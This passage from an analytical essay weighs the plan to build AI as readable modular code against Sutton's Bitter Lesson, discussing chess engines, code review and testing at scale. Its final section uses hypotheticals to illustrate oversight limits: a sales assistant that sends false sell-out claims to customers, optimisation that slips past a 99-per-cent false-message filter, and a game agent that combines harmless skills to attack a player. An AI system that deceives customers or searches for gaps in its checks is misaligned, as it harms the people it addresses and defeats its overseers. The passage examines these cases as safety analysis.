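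Sutton (2019) bases his objection in *The Bitter Lesson* on the history of AI. Researchers repeatedly built their own knowledge into their systems, which helped at first but later held progress back. General methods that could use more computing power eventually overtook these systems. The program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Computer Go followed a similar course twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems based on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

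Sutton's examples from vision include attempts to recognise objects by their edges or by generalised cylinders, which resemble Biederman's geons. He concludes that the contents of minds are too complex to build in by hand, and that developers should build only the methods for discovering those contents, mainly search and learning.

This is strong evidence against systems whose concepts people must choose and connect themselves. Conjecture's plan to put human knowledge back into the development process is especially vulnerable to this argument, and the company admitted that its approach would be slower. The argument is weaker against a system that discovers its own readable parts. Segerie and Gédéon reply that the lesson supports using compute and search, not necessarily deep learning, and that language models could use compute and search to write and test enormous numbers of programs.

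They cite an experiment in teaching a simulated robot to do a backflip. Researchers spent two hours writing a formula to reward the right movements, but the robot performed a more elegant backflip after training on about 900 human judgements. Later, a system called Eureka used a language model to write and improve such formulas, and its formulas outperformed those of human experts. Automated search can therefore find good, readable code where people struggle to write it. But these formulas only guided the training of a neural network, which controlled the robot.

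Segerie and Gédéon's evidence from chess is weaker than it first appears. The rating of Stockfish, a leading chess program, rose from 2,748 to 3,528 between versions 1 and 10, while its code stayed at about 14,000 lines. That is impressive for readable code, but much of the program's strength came from search. In 2020, version 12 added a neural network to evaluate positions, and by 2024 the developers had removed the handwritten evaluation. As Sutton would have expected, they replaced the readable chess knowledge but kept the readable search procedure.

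A comment on Drexler's post raises a related difficulty, which it calls "conservation of computation". If an unrestricted network needs complicated, opaque knowledge to do a task, a restricted system that does the task equally well probably needs it too. Training will then put that knowledge wherever the designers left room for it. Leaking concept scores and Steerling-8B's residual both fit this description, and a more powerful training process would presumably make better use of such gaps.

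Drexler replies that designers can give each component enough capacity and information for its task and not much more. The CUB audit partly supports him. Limiting each detector to a small square of the photo made the scores reveal much less about the species, but it also made the concepts somewhat less accurate. Designers can remove the excess capacity and information, but nobody has measured how much worse a general system would perform as a result.

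### Language models as programmers and reviewers

Segerie and Gédéon's reply to Sutton depends on language models that can write and check a huge amount of code, which was speculation when they published it in 2024. They noted that Watson, the program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, took about 100 person-years of work. They also quoted a forecast that the organisation behind a 2030 model could run enough copies of it to do 1.8 million years of work, an amount they considered comparable to the effort that went into Google's code.

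The part of the premise about writing code now looks much stronger. As of late 2026, language models write most of the code at the leading AI companies and often finish tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more, so a shortage of programmers is no longer a good reason to dismiss the plan.

But most of that code has a purpose somebody can specify, such as storing payments or training a network. Segerie and Gédéon think the crux is instead whether modular, explainable code can match networks at tasks like playing Go or writing text. The programs from LeaPR are the closest evidence so far, but they handle chess positions and simple images, which are far narrower domains than conversation. Better programmers will not help with a task if no readable program of manageable size can do it.

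Reviewing code is harder to automate than writing it. Segerie and Gédéon want language models to do the review, but somebody still has to decide which reported faults matter and whether a repair breaks something else.

A general AI written as code could also be too long for people to read. Segerie and Gédéon use macOS, which has about 100 million lines, as a guide. They calculate that a person who learned one concept every minute for 20 years would learn about 10 million concepts, or 100 million lines at ten lines per concept. A reviewer who read one line every two seconds, for eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would need about 28 years to read that much once. A team could divide the work, but then no member would have read the whole program.

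Tests can replace some of this reading. The database program SQLite has about 590 lines of tests for every line of code, and Segerie and Gédéon suggest having language models write tests on a similar scale. For 100 million lines of code, that would mean 59 billion lines of tests. Machines could run them, but each test needs a correct answer to compare with. A database should return exactly what somebody stored in it, but there is no such standard for deciding whether a contract term is unfair. If the same model writes the code, the tests and the review, it may make the same mistake in all three.

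Code also has to stay readable as it grows. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues examined language models that built their own libraries and found thousands of functions and proofs that later solutions almost never used. Newer models may organise their work better, but passing tests does not show that they do. Researchers could test readability by asking programmers new to the code to find and repair a planted fault, and measuring how much longer this takes as the program grows.

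### Harmful wholes made of harmless parts

A system may be dangerous even if every part is correct and readable. A transistor is easy to understand, but billions of them can run any program, including a malicious one, and somebody who watched each transistor would see nothing wrong. Dividing a system into smaller parts makes each part easier to check, but more of the system's behaviour then depends on how the parts are connected. The chess program that kept bringing its queen out early is a small example of this.

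Suppose a company builds a sales assistant from three parts. One drafts messages to customers, another predicts how many sales each message will produce, and a third sends the message with the highest prediction. An honest description of the product would bring 100 sales, and a false claim that it is about to sell out would bring 130. The assistant sends the false claim, even though no part contains an instruction to lie. The drafts are varied, the predictions are accurate, and the selection rule is one line long.

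An engineer could add a fourth part that rejects false messages. If it catches 99 per cent of them and the first part drafts a thousand false ones, about ten will get through. The selection rule will send one of those ten if it is expected to bring in more sales than the honest messages. A part that is nearly always right in an ordinary test can therefore fail often when another part searches for the cases it misses.

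Removing dangerous parts has similar limits. Segerie and Gédéon discuss an agent that plays the video game Minecraft with a library of skills, and propose deleting skills such as "combat humans" before anyone runs the agent. But the agent might still have separate functions to find the nearest moving figure, walk up to it and swing a tool. If it can combine functions freely, it could use these to attack a player. Engineers would also have to restrict which functions can follow one another.

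Defenders reply that people already build enormous systems from simple parts and keep them under control. Aircraft software and telephone networks work because engineers define narrow connections between components and test the components together. Limiting these connections can also rule out some failures in advance. For example, a component that drafts messages cannot use customers' medical records if it has no access to them. Drexler, like Segerie and Gédéon, prefers many specialised services to one general agent, which would limit what any single component can do.

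This reply is persuasive for systems whose purpose is narrow enough to specify. It is weaker for more general systems, because they are useful when they combine their abilities in ways nobody planned. With 10 million concepts there are about 50 trillion pairs. A computer that tested a million combinations a second could check every pair in less than two years, but checking every group of three would take about 5 million years. Engineers would have to choose which combinations to test, and they may not think of the harmful ones.

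An ordinary network has the same problem, and nobody can read what passes between its parts. The sales assistant, by contrast, could record every draft, prediction and choice. After a customer complained, an engineer could find the false message, see that the system chose it for its 130 predicted sales, and change the rule so that the system no longer chooses messages by predicted sales alone.
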